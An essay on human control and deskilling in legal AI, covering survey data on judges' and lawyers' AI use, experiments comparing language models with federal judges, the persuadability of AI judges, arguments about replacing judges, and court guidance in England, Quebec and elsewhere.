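# Human control, human capacity and the risk of deskilling in legal AI

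## What human control and capacity expansion mean in legal work

Human control and capacity expansion are two principles for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in courts and law firms. Human control requires that a person make the decision and answer for it, with the authority, information, time and skill to decide otherwise. Capacity expansion requires that a tool increase what people can do instead of replacing them. Courts and international bodies usually put the two forward together, but a tool that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. A lawyer may do better work with a tool but, after relying on it for a year, do worse work without it. A lawyer who has lost skill in this way is also less able to notice the tool's errors.

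### The tools and the people who use them

The oldest of the three kinds of tool that matter here is the risk assessment tool, which produces a statistical score predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court. Judges consult these scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and grouped it by three questions: how accurately the scores predict, how they compare with human predictions, and how they change judges' decisions. Human control depends mostly on how judges respond to the scores, and the two reviewers found substantial gaps in the research on that question.

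Research and drafting assistants are newer and run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and write drafts. An LLM on its own can produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a case or passage that does not exist. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model first fetches documents and then answers from them, with citations.

Some assistants go beyond research and recommend an outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reviewing default judgments, which a claimant can win when the defendant never responds. The team worked with courthouse attorneys and judges on the tool, which recommends what to do with a case and quotes the original filings so that the reviewer can check each point. In 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior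 Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgment, the team found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller one, and 32% had errors that someone should have corrected first. Unaided human reviewers miss errors like these, so a fair assessment of any legal AI tool has to start from how well people do the job now.

An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps alone. A lawyer might ask one to find the relevant cases, read them, draft a motion and check the citations, and see nothing until the motion is finished. In *More than tools*, US magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) tells fellow judges that she expects agents to require different skills and a different type of supervision. Her expectation is reasonable because a lawyer can read every word of the finished motion and still not learn which cases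 the agent found and dropped.

The best figures on judges come from a US survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Northwestern University. In December 2025 the team emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in its study population, and 112 answered. More than 60% of those who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only 4.5% used AI to inform decisions, 1.8% to make them, and 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases.

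The judges who responded may not be representative. Fewer than one in four replied, only six of them sat on courts of appeals, and interest in AI or embarrassment about it may have affected who answered. Some answers were also inconsistent. About half of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of them had just reported using one of the listed tools at least rarely. Judges may also know little about what their clerks do, as several admitted. The survey is a year old, so the true figures for late 2026 are probably higher.

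Guidance and disclosure are less consistent elsewhere. In a 2023 survey that UNESCO (2024) used to justify new guidance, 44% of people working in justice systems used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. In *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, Motta (2026) used data from Brazil's National Council of Justice to report that judges' use of AI had risen sharply and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it.

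Estimates of how many lawyers use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. The National Association for Law Placement and its foundation surveyed 409 people who graduated from Canadian law schools in 2022. According to Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, 54% used AI regularly or as an essential part of daily work, 30% had access but rarely used it, and 16% did not use it at all. The comparable figure for regular or occasional use among US graduates was 48%. Companies that sell legal AI report much higher use. The figure was 94% of 543 UK legal professionals in LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, from mid-2026, and 86% of 300 US in-house legal professionals in Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), up from 23% in 2024. These surveys cover different groups, so comparisons between them are limited, but including the Canadians who rarely use AI raises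 their total to 84%. Much of the gap may therefore depend on whether occasional users are counted.

Firms as institutions are further behind. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports an industry survey, released in November, in which 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier. The share was 56% among firms with at least 150 lawyers. Of those large firms, 95% had clear policies on AI in client matters, compared with 26% of lawyers practising alone.

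### Where the two principles come from

Both principles appear in the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), an expert body of the Council of Europe. The charter was the first European instrument to set out principles for AI in the courts, and the last of its five principles, "under user control", covers both capacity and control. To expand capacity, AI tools must increase the user's autonomy and not restrict it. To preserve control, legal professionals should be able, at any moment, to go back to the judicial decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result because of the particular features of the case. In a note published with the charter, CEPEJ (2018) expressly applied this to judges. Litigants are also users, and they have a right to know whether AI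 has processed their case and to object, so that a court hears them directly.

The charter covers the authority and information parts of the definition of human control given above well, but covers the other parts only thinly. It calls for "computer literacy programmes", which teach people about the tool, but does not address how judges would keep the legal skill they need to disagree with it. This is perhaps unsurprising, because in 2018 European judges did not seem to use predictive software daily, according to CEPEJ, and no one yet had an assistant that could write a passable judgment.

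The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers, came closer to filling this gap. Its experts proposed four principles for AI in legal systems, which Eileen Lach, formerly the institute's general counsel, and Nicolas Economou, chair of its law committee on AI ethics, explained in an article for Bloomberg Law. Effectiveness requires that a tool do what it is for. Competence requires that the people who operate it be fit to do so. Accountability requires that responsibility can be apportioned among those who make, buy, deploy and operate it. Transparency requires enough information to judge how far it deserves trust. Competence and accountability are both parts of human control, though the list does not name it. Lach and Economou argued that patients submit to a surgeon because a profession has defined what a surgeon must know, whereas judges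 and lawyers decide for themselves whether they are fit to use AI, and that most are not. Here too, though, competence means skill in using and interpreting AI, and does not cover whether the user can still do the legal work.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) extended the ideas beyond Europe and the engineering profession. UNESCO wants AI to strengthen "human-led justice", and the law firm OlarteMoure includes human oversight in the 15 principles it lists in *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. National judiciaries have adopted similar language. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, commits the judiciary of England and Wales to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making".

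These formulas don't specify whose capacity a tool should expand, or in what sense. Dominguez Braswell has in mind litigants, who might use an agent to understand forms and procedure. Alan Albright, in *Judges On AI*, is thinking of judges like himself, who could hand over administrative and organising work and gain time for contested issues. Being able to do the work unaided matters a good deal for a judge or lawyer who must keep supervising the tool, but it hardly matters for a tenant filling in a form for the only court case of her life.

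### Working with the tool and working without it

Assisted performance is how well or how fast someone works with a tool, and unassisted ability is how well the same person works without it. A tool expands capacity in the ordinary sense if it raises assisted performance. To expand capacity in the strict sense, it must also raise unassisted ability.

A lawyer's work with AI can improve while her ability to work without it declines. Suppose a junior lawyer joins a firm in January and writes research memos without AI. Each takes her a day, and her supervising partner would give them 6 out of 10. The firm then buys an AI assistant. By December she finishes a memo in half a day, the memos deserve an 8, and the partner, who sees only the finished memos, concludes that she has learned a great deal. Then the system fails one afternoon, and the memo she has to write alone deserves a 5.

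Her assisted performance has gone up by two marks and her unassisted ability has gone down by one. Both are possible because she wrote the December memos with the help of software. Had she spent the year writing memos herself, she might have reached a 7, though nobody at the firm can observe this. In that case, her unassisted ability is two marks below what it could have been, one because she lost skill and one because she never built it. To find out whether anything like this happens to real lawyers, researchers need to test them without the tool, ideally in a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns the tool by chance so that differences in results can be attributed to it.

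Whether the junior is worse off depends on what her job includes. If she only had to produce memos, it would be hard to argue that she is, because the client got a good memo sooner, the system rarely fails, and people gave up long division for calculators without much harm. But the firm also expects her to check the assistant's work. If the assistant misses a recent appeal decision that changes the answer, somebody has to sense that the memo is too neat and go looking. For that she has to rely on her unassisted ability, which is a 5, rather than the 8 she reaches with the assistant.

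### Why control depends on skill

This difficulty is older than legal AI. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described it in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the operators of industrial processes. Researchers were still studying the problems it described when an IEEE journal published a retrospective of the same title, *Ironies of Automation* (2017).

Bainbridge described how designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to automate them away but never quite succeed. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", in a passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). Usually they must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails, which requires cognitive skill to diagnose the fault and manual skill to control the process. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly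 to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may no longer have it. Operators are also likely to have to take over when something unusual has happened and the plant needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, which later operators lack.

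*AI and the ironies of automation* carries the point over to people who check the output of LLMs. For legal work the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person controls a decision only if she could decide otherwise for a good reason.
2. To have such a reason, she must be able to recognise when the tool's output is wrong or incomplete.
3. Recognising that takes much the same skill as doing the work.
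4. The tool now does the work, so she exercises the skill less, or never acquires it.
5. Unless something else keeps the skill alive, her control weakens, even though her formal authority stays exactly as it was.

The third step needs the most scrutiny. Checking work is often easier than doing it. A reviewer who sees the assistant's recommendation beside the quoted filing needs little legal skill to catch a wrong sum of money. However, some errors do not show up in such a comparison. Jaitley and colleagues note that specialist legal tools can reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other mistakes, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate. To catch a wrong summary, the reviewer must read the case and understand it. Even an accurate quotation will not reveal an authority that the tool failed to find. The argument therefore applies most strongly to work that calls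 for judgement about what is missing, and least to comparing two figures.

The fourth step is an empirical claim, and Bainbridge's operators are only an analogy for it. Distinguishing a precedent, unlike turning a valve, is not a physical skill. Lawyers also have advantages that control-room operators lack, including more time, an opponent with a strong incentive to find the mistake, and a court of appeal. Several of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey worried about skill atrophy, but their worry does not show that it is happening. The argument establishes only that if legal skill fades when a tool takes over the work, human control fades with it, and requiring a human to sign the decision will not restore it.

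### Five ways for it to go wrong

Even a skilled reviewer can rely too heavily on a tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. For example, a law clerk might have a statute open that sets the time limit for a claim at two years, but write three because an AI assistant gave that figure. Without the statute at hand, this would be an ordinary mistake rather than automation bias.

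Anchoring, the pull that a first number, draft or suggestion exerts on later judgement, is subtler because it can affect even someone who rejects the suggestion. Suppose a judge would have imposed a sentence of 20 months on her own, but a tool recommends 36. She thinks that far too harsh and imposes 28. The recommendation has added eight months to the sentence, even though her decision counts as an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and so looks like effective human control.

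In both cases the person is still working on the problem, but with substantive delegation she may not be. Substantive delegation means asking the tool to assess the right outcome, or to write the reasoning or the order, without much input of one's own. A judge delegates in this sense if she uploads both sides' briefs and asks who should win, but not if she reaches a decision, writes out her reasons and then asks for a grammar check.

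The other two failures concern what happens to skill over time. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already had, because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. An appellate lawyer who used to read every precedent in full, but has read only AI summaries for three years, may no longer notice the qualification on which a holding depends. Failure to acquire skill happens to beginners. For example, a trainee never learns to compare two versions of a contract clause by clause, because the tool did the comparisons that would have taught him. The lawyer can refresh a skill she once had, while the trainee has to learn his from scratch and may not know that he lacks it.

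The two also require different tests. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing a person's current work with her earlier work, but a beginner has no earlier work, so they must compare him with others who trained without the tool. That comparison group is shrinking. In a survey that Mach describes, 97% of the Canadian lawyers who graduated in 2022 said they had not used AI tools during their studies. AI may have affected their skills since, but they learned the basics of legal research and writing without it. Later classes have had the tools available from the start.

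## Deciding whether a case needs a human decision-maker

If AI decided a case alone, there would be no human reviewer to over-rely on it or lose skill. So whoever introduces AI into a court or tribunal has to ask whether the case needs a human decision-maker before asking how to keep a person in control.

### The case for replacement

Zoe McCallum argued bluntly for AI judges in November 2026. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises McCallum's argument that AI understands the law completely, makes decisions that do not vary with the time of day, now invents far less than it did, and is far less biased than humans. AI arbitration platforms also promise faster and dramatically cheaper decisions, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner.

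Human inconsistency can do serious harm. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York bail judges with a statistical model that had the same information. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court, and the model predicted this much better than they did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the model instead of judges could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

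The argument is most powerful for people who now get no decision at all. Suppose 100 tenants each have a good claim to an $800 deposit. Going to court is slow and confusing, so only 20 of them sue, the judge gets 90% of the cases right, and 18 tenants recover their money. An AI tribunal that is free and answers within a day might attract 90 of them. Even if it got only 80% of cases right, 72 would recover their money. The AI is a worse judge in this example, yet four times as many tenants get what the law owes them. (Cheap claims would attract tenants with bad cases too, and the AI would wrongly uphold one in five of those.)

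The case for replacement then runs roughly as follows:

1. A good decision-maker applies the law correctly and consistently, at a price and speed that let people use it.
2. In some kinds of case, AI does this at least as well as the human decision-makers people can actually reach.
3. In those cases, nothing else about a human judge is worth the extra cost and delay.
4. So AI should decide them.

### What happened when AI models took judges' places

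The best evidence on whether AI applies the law correctly comes from two experiments by Posner and Shivam Saran, who gave AI models the same cases that other researchers had given to US federal judges.

*Judge AI* concerns a simulated appeal at the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The appeal turned on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the original experiment, varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Half of the judges received a precedent under which the conviction should be upheld, and the other half one under which it should be overturned. Some read about a remorseful defendant who worked for reconciliation after the war, and others about a defendant who publicly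 ridiculed the tribunal. The legal question does not depend on the defendant's character, so someone who simply follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the character.

The 31 federal judges did roughly the opposite. They were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent made no detectable difference. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favored reversal, and the defendant's character had no significant effect. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, while only about 40% of the judges did. In this respect GPT-4o resembled the 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested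 separately.

These results call for caution because they come from one case and a small group of judges, who had an hour to decide it. Running one model a hundred times is also more like asking one person a hundred times than polling a hundred judges. GPT-4o could not process the whole file, so it worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, which may have removed subtle cues about character. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and 12 of the repeats produced results closer to the students' than to the judges'. The model read the full texts in eight of the repeats, and three of those eight showed the judges' kind of sympathy, while one showed the reverse.

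War crimes appeals are rare, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case, a car accident. A driver injures his friend, and a court values her pain, suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap, and the judge must choose which state's law applies. A Wyoming judge follows a rule, which leaves little room for judgement, and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota judge follows a standard, which leaves more room, and applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann, who designed this experiment, took that to be the state where both people lived. They varied the legal test, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

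The 61 federal judges who took part chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, close to chance, while GPT-5 chose it in all 200 of its runs.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 US federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

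Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the sympathetic party here. The most advanced models made no mistakes, so the objection that AI judges misapply clear rules is already out of date.

### Why following the law more strictly is not the same as judging better

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is nearly twice as good a judge as the humans, partly because they question which answers were counted as correct. South Dakota's standard requires courts to weigh several factors, including where the injury happened, and the legal materials permit departures from the law of the parties' shared home state. A judge who chose the other state's law may have been using the discretion that the standard gives. Discretion cannot explain all the results, though, because Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion, and only about a third of them followed it when it required the Kansas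 cap and the injured woman was the sympathetic party.

A better explanation may be that the judges thought the cap unjust. The case file describes the woman's injuries in gruesome detail. Judges applied the cap in 31% of their decisions, although the law called for it in 46%, and they avoided it more under the standard than under the rule. GPT-5 applied it whenever the materials called for it. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap, though because it violated the right to a jury trial rather than because it was unjust. Legal realists hold that such departures help to develop the law and keep it acceptable to the public, which would mean that GPT-5's perfect compliance should not count as a perfect score.

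In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students do. They argue that if its decisions were better than the judges', students would make better judges than professionals, which hardly anyone believes. I would not put much weight on this argument. A supporter of strict rule-following could reply that the students did decide this appeal better, but that this doesn't make them better judges overall, because a judge must also run a trial, assess witnesses and command respect.

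The realist defence of the judges also has a weakness. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a losing party could not have challenged its influence on appeal. Posner's lecture lists as an obstacle to AI judges the possibility that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but the judges in his own experiment have the same problem.

The two experiments therefore suggest only that, when the facts are agreed and the rule is clear, the best models apply the rule more reliably than judges who are short of time and have no clerks or colleagues to consult. Posner and Saran doubt that any objective standard could settle whether a court should apply the rule strictly in a particular case. They would consider letting AI decide low-stakes disputes, subject to review by human judges, when people agree that the rules should be applied mechanically.

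### How far good advocacy sways an AI judge

Not every case has a clear rule. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing ability, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges, each a specific combination of model and settings, then decided the cases in 24,000 trials.

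Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so over many trials the merits should favour no advocate. An AI judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would side with each advocate half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate is from one half. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, the score is (75 − 25) / (2 × 100), or 0.25. The score is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins.

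All 20 AI judges were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These figures are weaker evidence against AI judges than they first appear. Courts hear both sides so that a better argument can change the outcome, and a question that divided appeal judges may have no right answer for a good argument to obscure. It is also not known how persuadable human judges are by the same measure. Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?* that finding out would require experiments on judges. The worry is that a party who can pay for the better advocate, human or AI, gains an advantage unrelated to the merits. Wealthy litigants already have that advantage, and it is unclear whether AI judges would enlarge it.

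In a further test, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared in trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the AI judge. Even among the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range was 11% to 18%. These reversals had no legal justification, because the facts and arguments were the same. An AI judge with a low persuadability score can also be unreliable. GPT-5-nano, a small model, looked the hardest to persuade on its lowest reasoning setting, but it changed its answer in 58% of the swapped trials, so it was probably choosing more or less at random.

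Newer models may well do better on hard cases, as they did on the choice-of-law problem. For now, good evidence supports the promise of consistency only where the law gives a clear answer.

### Arguments from legitimacy

*Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) asks whether AI's decisions would be law in the full sense if AI no longer made any of these errors. Avery calls problems such as bias and opacity "easy" because people can at least imagine what solving them would involve. The hard problem is whether law made by AI can be as legitimate as law made by people, even if the texts are identical. Avery groups the arguments that it cannot into two families.

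The arguments in one family start from deliberation:

1. A fair hearing promises that a responsible person will listen to the parties, weigh what they say and stand behind the reasons for the decision.
2. AI can produce reasons, but it cannot take part in this exchange or answer for the result.
3. So an AI decision lacks something that gives law its authority, however accurate it is.

Avery's example is a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. An AI system might process her statement and apply the rules perfectly, but she would still not have had what a hearing is meant to give her. A legal positivist, who holds that law gets its authority from the procedure that produced it, could reply that AI decisions are law if a legislature authorises them. Avery answers that this would make them valid but not legitimate in the eyes of the people they bind. A more practical reply is that many litigants,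 such as the debtors in the Los Angeles default judgments, do not get such a hearing now. The deliberation argument is a good reason to give a human hearing to anyone who wants one, but a weaker reason to make someone wait months for a hearing she would gladly give up.

The other family concerns the judge's point of view. When legal rules don't settle a case, the judge must make a moral judgement. According to Joshua Davis, whose work Avery discusses, moral judgement needs someone with a first-person perspective, who can hold reasons as her own and take the blame for acting on them. If AI has no such perspective, it cannot properly decide these cases. One reply disputes the premise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought human consciousness might be a kind of illusion, and Avery notes that AI may be conscious without our realising it. A more useful reply for anyone designing a tribunal is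 that the argument covers only cases the rules don't settle, and checking whether a claimant filed on time, for example, needs no moral judgement.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that AI may help judges manage large volumes of material but should never displace them. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he holds that judging depends on moral and emotional response as well as logic, that AI cannot empathise, and that people will accept an unwelcome decision less readily from a machine. Downes adds that people sense variations in a situation that they cannot name or explain. But in an example from *Judge AI*, such responses helped a defendant with an attractive life story and hurt one without, though neither story was relevant to the question being decided. Empathy belongs in a decision when the law makes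 a person's circumstances matter, as it often does in sentencing and family cases. Elsewhere it can amount to bias, and nobody can challenge an impression that cannot be put into words.

Another argument for human decision-makers is that they divide power. Different judges bring different experience and values to the same kind of case, and their disagreements give higher courts competing views to choose between. Voters and politicians have some influence over judges through appointments. One AI system that decided every such case would remove much of that variety and give great influence to whoever builds and configures it. Both Posner and Saran papers raise the loss of variety, and *Silicon Formalism* adds the loss of public influence. In their data, GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it got South Dakota's standard right every time and Wyoming's rule wrong every time. If it had been the only judge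 in Wyoming, every litigant with such a case would have had the wrong law applied.

A defender of AI judges can reply that an error like this is easier to find than the scattered errors of 61 people, and that one correction would fix it everywhere. Courts could also use several systems and compare them. That is a good reply as long as someone outside the system looks for errors and can order the correction.

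### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

AI has already begun to replace human decision-makers in private disputes. In arbitration, people take a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court and agree to accept the result. Suttle reports that the American Arbitration Association, a large arbitration provider, launched an AI arbitrator in 2026. The association's chief technology officer says the idea is "to let the AI lead", while the human's role is to "review and validate the AI's output".

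This arrangement puts the human in a secondary role, and whether it preserves human control depends on how she reviews the award. She may be in control of the decision if she reads the file and reaches her own view before approving the award, but if she only checks that a finished award looks reasonable, she is not, and the parties get an AI decision that a human has signed. Her review makes the awards more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

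The parties' consent does more to justify the service than the reviewer does. Two companies that want a fast, cheap answer can reasonably accept an AI arbitrator, just as they could choose an engineer or a retired judge. The justification is much weaker if one party is a customer who accepted standard terms years before the dispute. To be meaningful, the choice would have to come after the dispute arises, with a human arbitrator available at a price the weaker party can afford. Courts also keep some control over arbitration. Quebec courts recently annulled an award that appeared to be substantially the work of AI.

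### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that people dislike the idea of AI deciding legal cases. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) describe a representative German survey on 71 uses of AI, in which people rated deciding legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit. Other representative studies in Germany and the Netherlands found low approval for AI in the legal system. Kieslich and colleagues asked 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice and AI that proposes a settlement in place of a judge. Respondents named a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other, which a single approval score cannot show.

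There is also evidence, according to Avery, that law loses some of its perceived authority when machines write it. In one earlier study, Avery described a court's ruling on the use of a public park in three versions. The text of the ruling was the same in each, but the court worked alone in the first, used AI for research in the second, and merely approved what an AI had researched and drafted in the third.

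Lord Sumption's prediction about unwelcome decisions therefore has some support. But these studies ask people to judge AI in the abstract or from a short description. Someone who has waited a year for a hearing over $800 might answer differently if the choice were between an AI decision this week and no decision at all. A court considering AI decisions should put that choice to its own litigants, and ask the losers afterwards whether they thought the process was fair.

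### Sorting cases

Supporters and opponents of AI judges could agree on which facts about a case matter, even if they disagree about which cases need a human decision-maker. Four facts seem most useful.

The stakes of a case depend on whether anyone can undo a mistake, as well as on how much money is involved. A refund leaves a wrongly fined driver roughly where she was, but a person wrongly jailed for a month cannot get that time back.

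Consent should be informed and given after the dispute has arisen, and silence does not count as consent. Anyone who declines should still have access to a human decision-maker.

The need for discretion is harder to assess from a case's label. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr think a case calls for human judgement if the law did not anticipate its facts, if the legal standard is too imprecise to settle the case even when the facts are agreed, or if someone must weigh things that have no common measure. A tribunal could screen for these features before an AI decides anything.

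Finally, the losing party should be able to appeal to a human at little or no cost, and that person should consider the case afresh. This requires people who can still judge cases well. Thomas A. Smith, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), argues that deferring to a machine's better advice can be sound every time and still, over a career, erode the capacities that human control depends on. He sees a particular danger in institutions that ask for reasons only from people who depart from a recommendation. An appeal tribunal could reduce that danger by also asking for reasons from people who follow the recommendation.

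| | Parking fine | Small debt | Custody dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low, and a refund corrects most mistakes | Low for the lender, sometimes high for the debtor | Very high and hard to reverse |
| Consent | The driver can choose an AI decision | Often missing, because the debtor never responds | Parents can consent, but a young child cannot |
| Need for discretion | Usually little | Usually little | Great |
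| Human appeal | Easy to provide | Useful only if the debtor knows about the case | Often too late to restore what the child has lost |
| Who should decide | AI, with a human on request | AI if both sides agree, otherwise a human | A human |

Parking fines are the best candidates for AI decisions because most disputes about them depend on a few facts, such as when the ticket expired. But a driver who overstayed because her passenger had collapsed is asking for mercy as well as a correct reading of the rule, and she should be able to reach a person free of charge. That would give Avery's litigant her hearing while still letting drivers who only want an answer get one quickly.

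The small debt claim looks just as mechanical, since someone has to check the amount, the dates and whether the lender is suing the right person, but here the debtor is absent. If an AI wrongly grants judgment for $1,200 against someone who never opened the letter about the claim, she may not find out until money is taken from her wages. A sensible compromise would let the AI return a defective claim to the lender without human involvement, because the lender is present and can correct or contest it, but require a person to approve any judgment against someone who has not responded.

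In a custody dispute, a judge may have to weigh a stable school against a closer relationship with one parent, and no rule fixes how much each should count. Both parents might prefer a quick AI decision, but the child, who has the most at stake, cannot agree to it. An appeal is a poor safeguard because the child may have spent a year in the wrong home by the time a human judge hears it. Even someone persuaded by the case for replacing judges with AI has good reason to keep a human judge here.

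## Dividing legal work between people and AI

If a court keeps a human judge for some kind of case, it still has to say which parts of her work a tool may do. Telling her to make the decision herself is not enough, because she makes many smaller choices on the way to a result, and if a tool makes most of them, she may have little left to decide.

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who owes $3,600, or three months' rent. The tenant replies that she stopped paying because the heating had failed. Local law lets a tenant withhold rent if the landlord knew of a serious defect and did not repair it within a reasonable time, but the landlord insists that nobody told him. The case file has 140 pages, 60 of them text messages between the two. In January, during an exchange about a parking space, the tenant wrote, "freezing in here again, baby is sleeping in her coat". The landlord did not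 answer that part, and she never sent anything that looked like a repair request.

### The steps in a judgment

A judgment in this case takes about nine steps:

1. Intake: court staff register the claim, check the fee and set a hearing date.
2. Summary of the file: someone reduces the 140 pages to the few that seem to matter.
3. Legal research: someone finds the statute on withholding rent and the cases on what counts as notice of a defect.
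4. Characterising the facts: the judge decides what the facts amount to in law, including whether a complaint about the cold was notice.
5. Weighing evidence and credibility: the landlord testifies that he never read the message to the end, and the judge decides whether to believe him.
6. Choosing the outcome: she can order the eviction, dismiss the claim, or perhaps give the tenant time to pay part of the money.
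7. Writing the reasons: she explains to both of them, and to any appeal court, why she reached that result.
8. Editing: she corrects and shortens the text.
9. Signing: she issues the judgment in her own name and answers for it.

Real cases rarely follow this order. If someone summarises the file before anyone has asked whether an informal complaint can count as notice, the summary will probably omit the January message. The summary in step 2 then determines the outcome of step 4, although nobody intended it to. Later steps can also change earlier ones. A judge sometimes discovers while writing her reasons that she cannot justify the result she had in mind.

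### Where courts draw the line

Five sets of rules and guidance from England and Wales, Canada, India and the United States all leave the final decision and the signature to a judge. They differ on the use of AI for summaries, research and the reasons for the decision.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as "potentially useful" and legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended". The judiciary's position statement of 9 October 2026, which complements the guidance, adds limits on the decision itself. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every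 AI output used in judicial work, according to a passage quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

Neither list in the guidance mentions drafting a judgment, so much depends on what "displace" means. If a judge reads an AI analysis of the January message, finds it convincing and adopts it, it is hard to say whether the tool has displaced her reasoning or only informed it. She would not generally have to tell the parties she had used it, because the guidance does not require judges to describe their preparatory work.

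Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts up to the Court of Appeal, adopted joint guidelines in 2026, some months after a newspaper found references to non-existent cases in a Quebec decision. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to locate information in specified sources. They may not use it to characterise facts, assess credibility or determine the outcome, or to draft the parts of a decision that do so. The prohibition covers any use that has the "effect or purpose" of doing these things, so a judge can break it without intending to.

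The same guidelines tell Quebec judges not to give AI tools their draft judgments or notes about ongoing cases, for reasons of confidentiality, so the permission to edit covers only their other writing. This restriction may change, since the Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* presents the guidelines as a framework particularly for the period before each court has its own secure tool.

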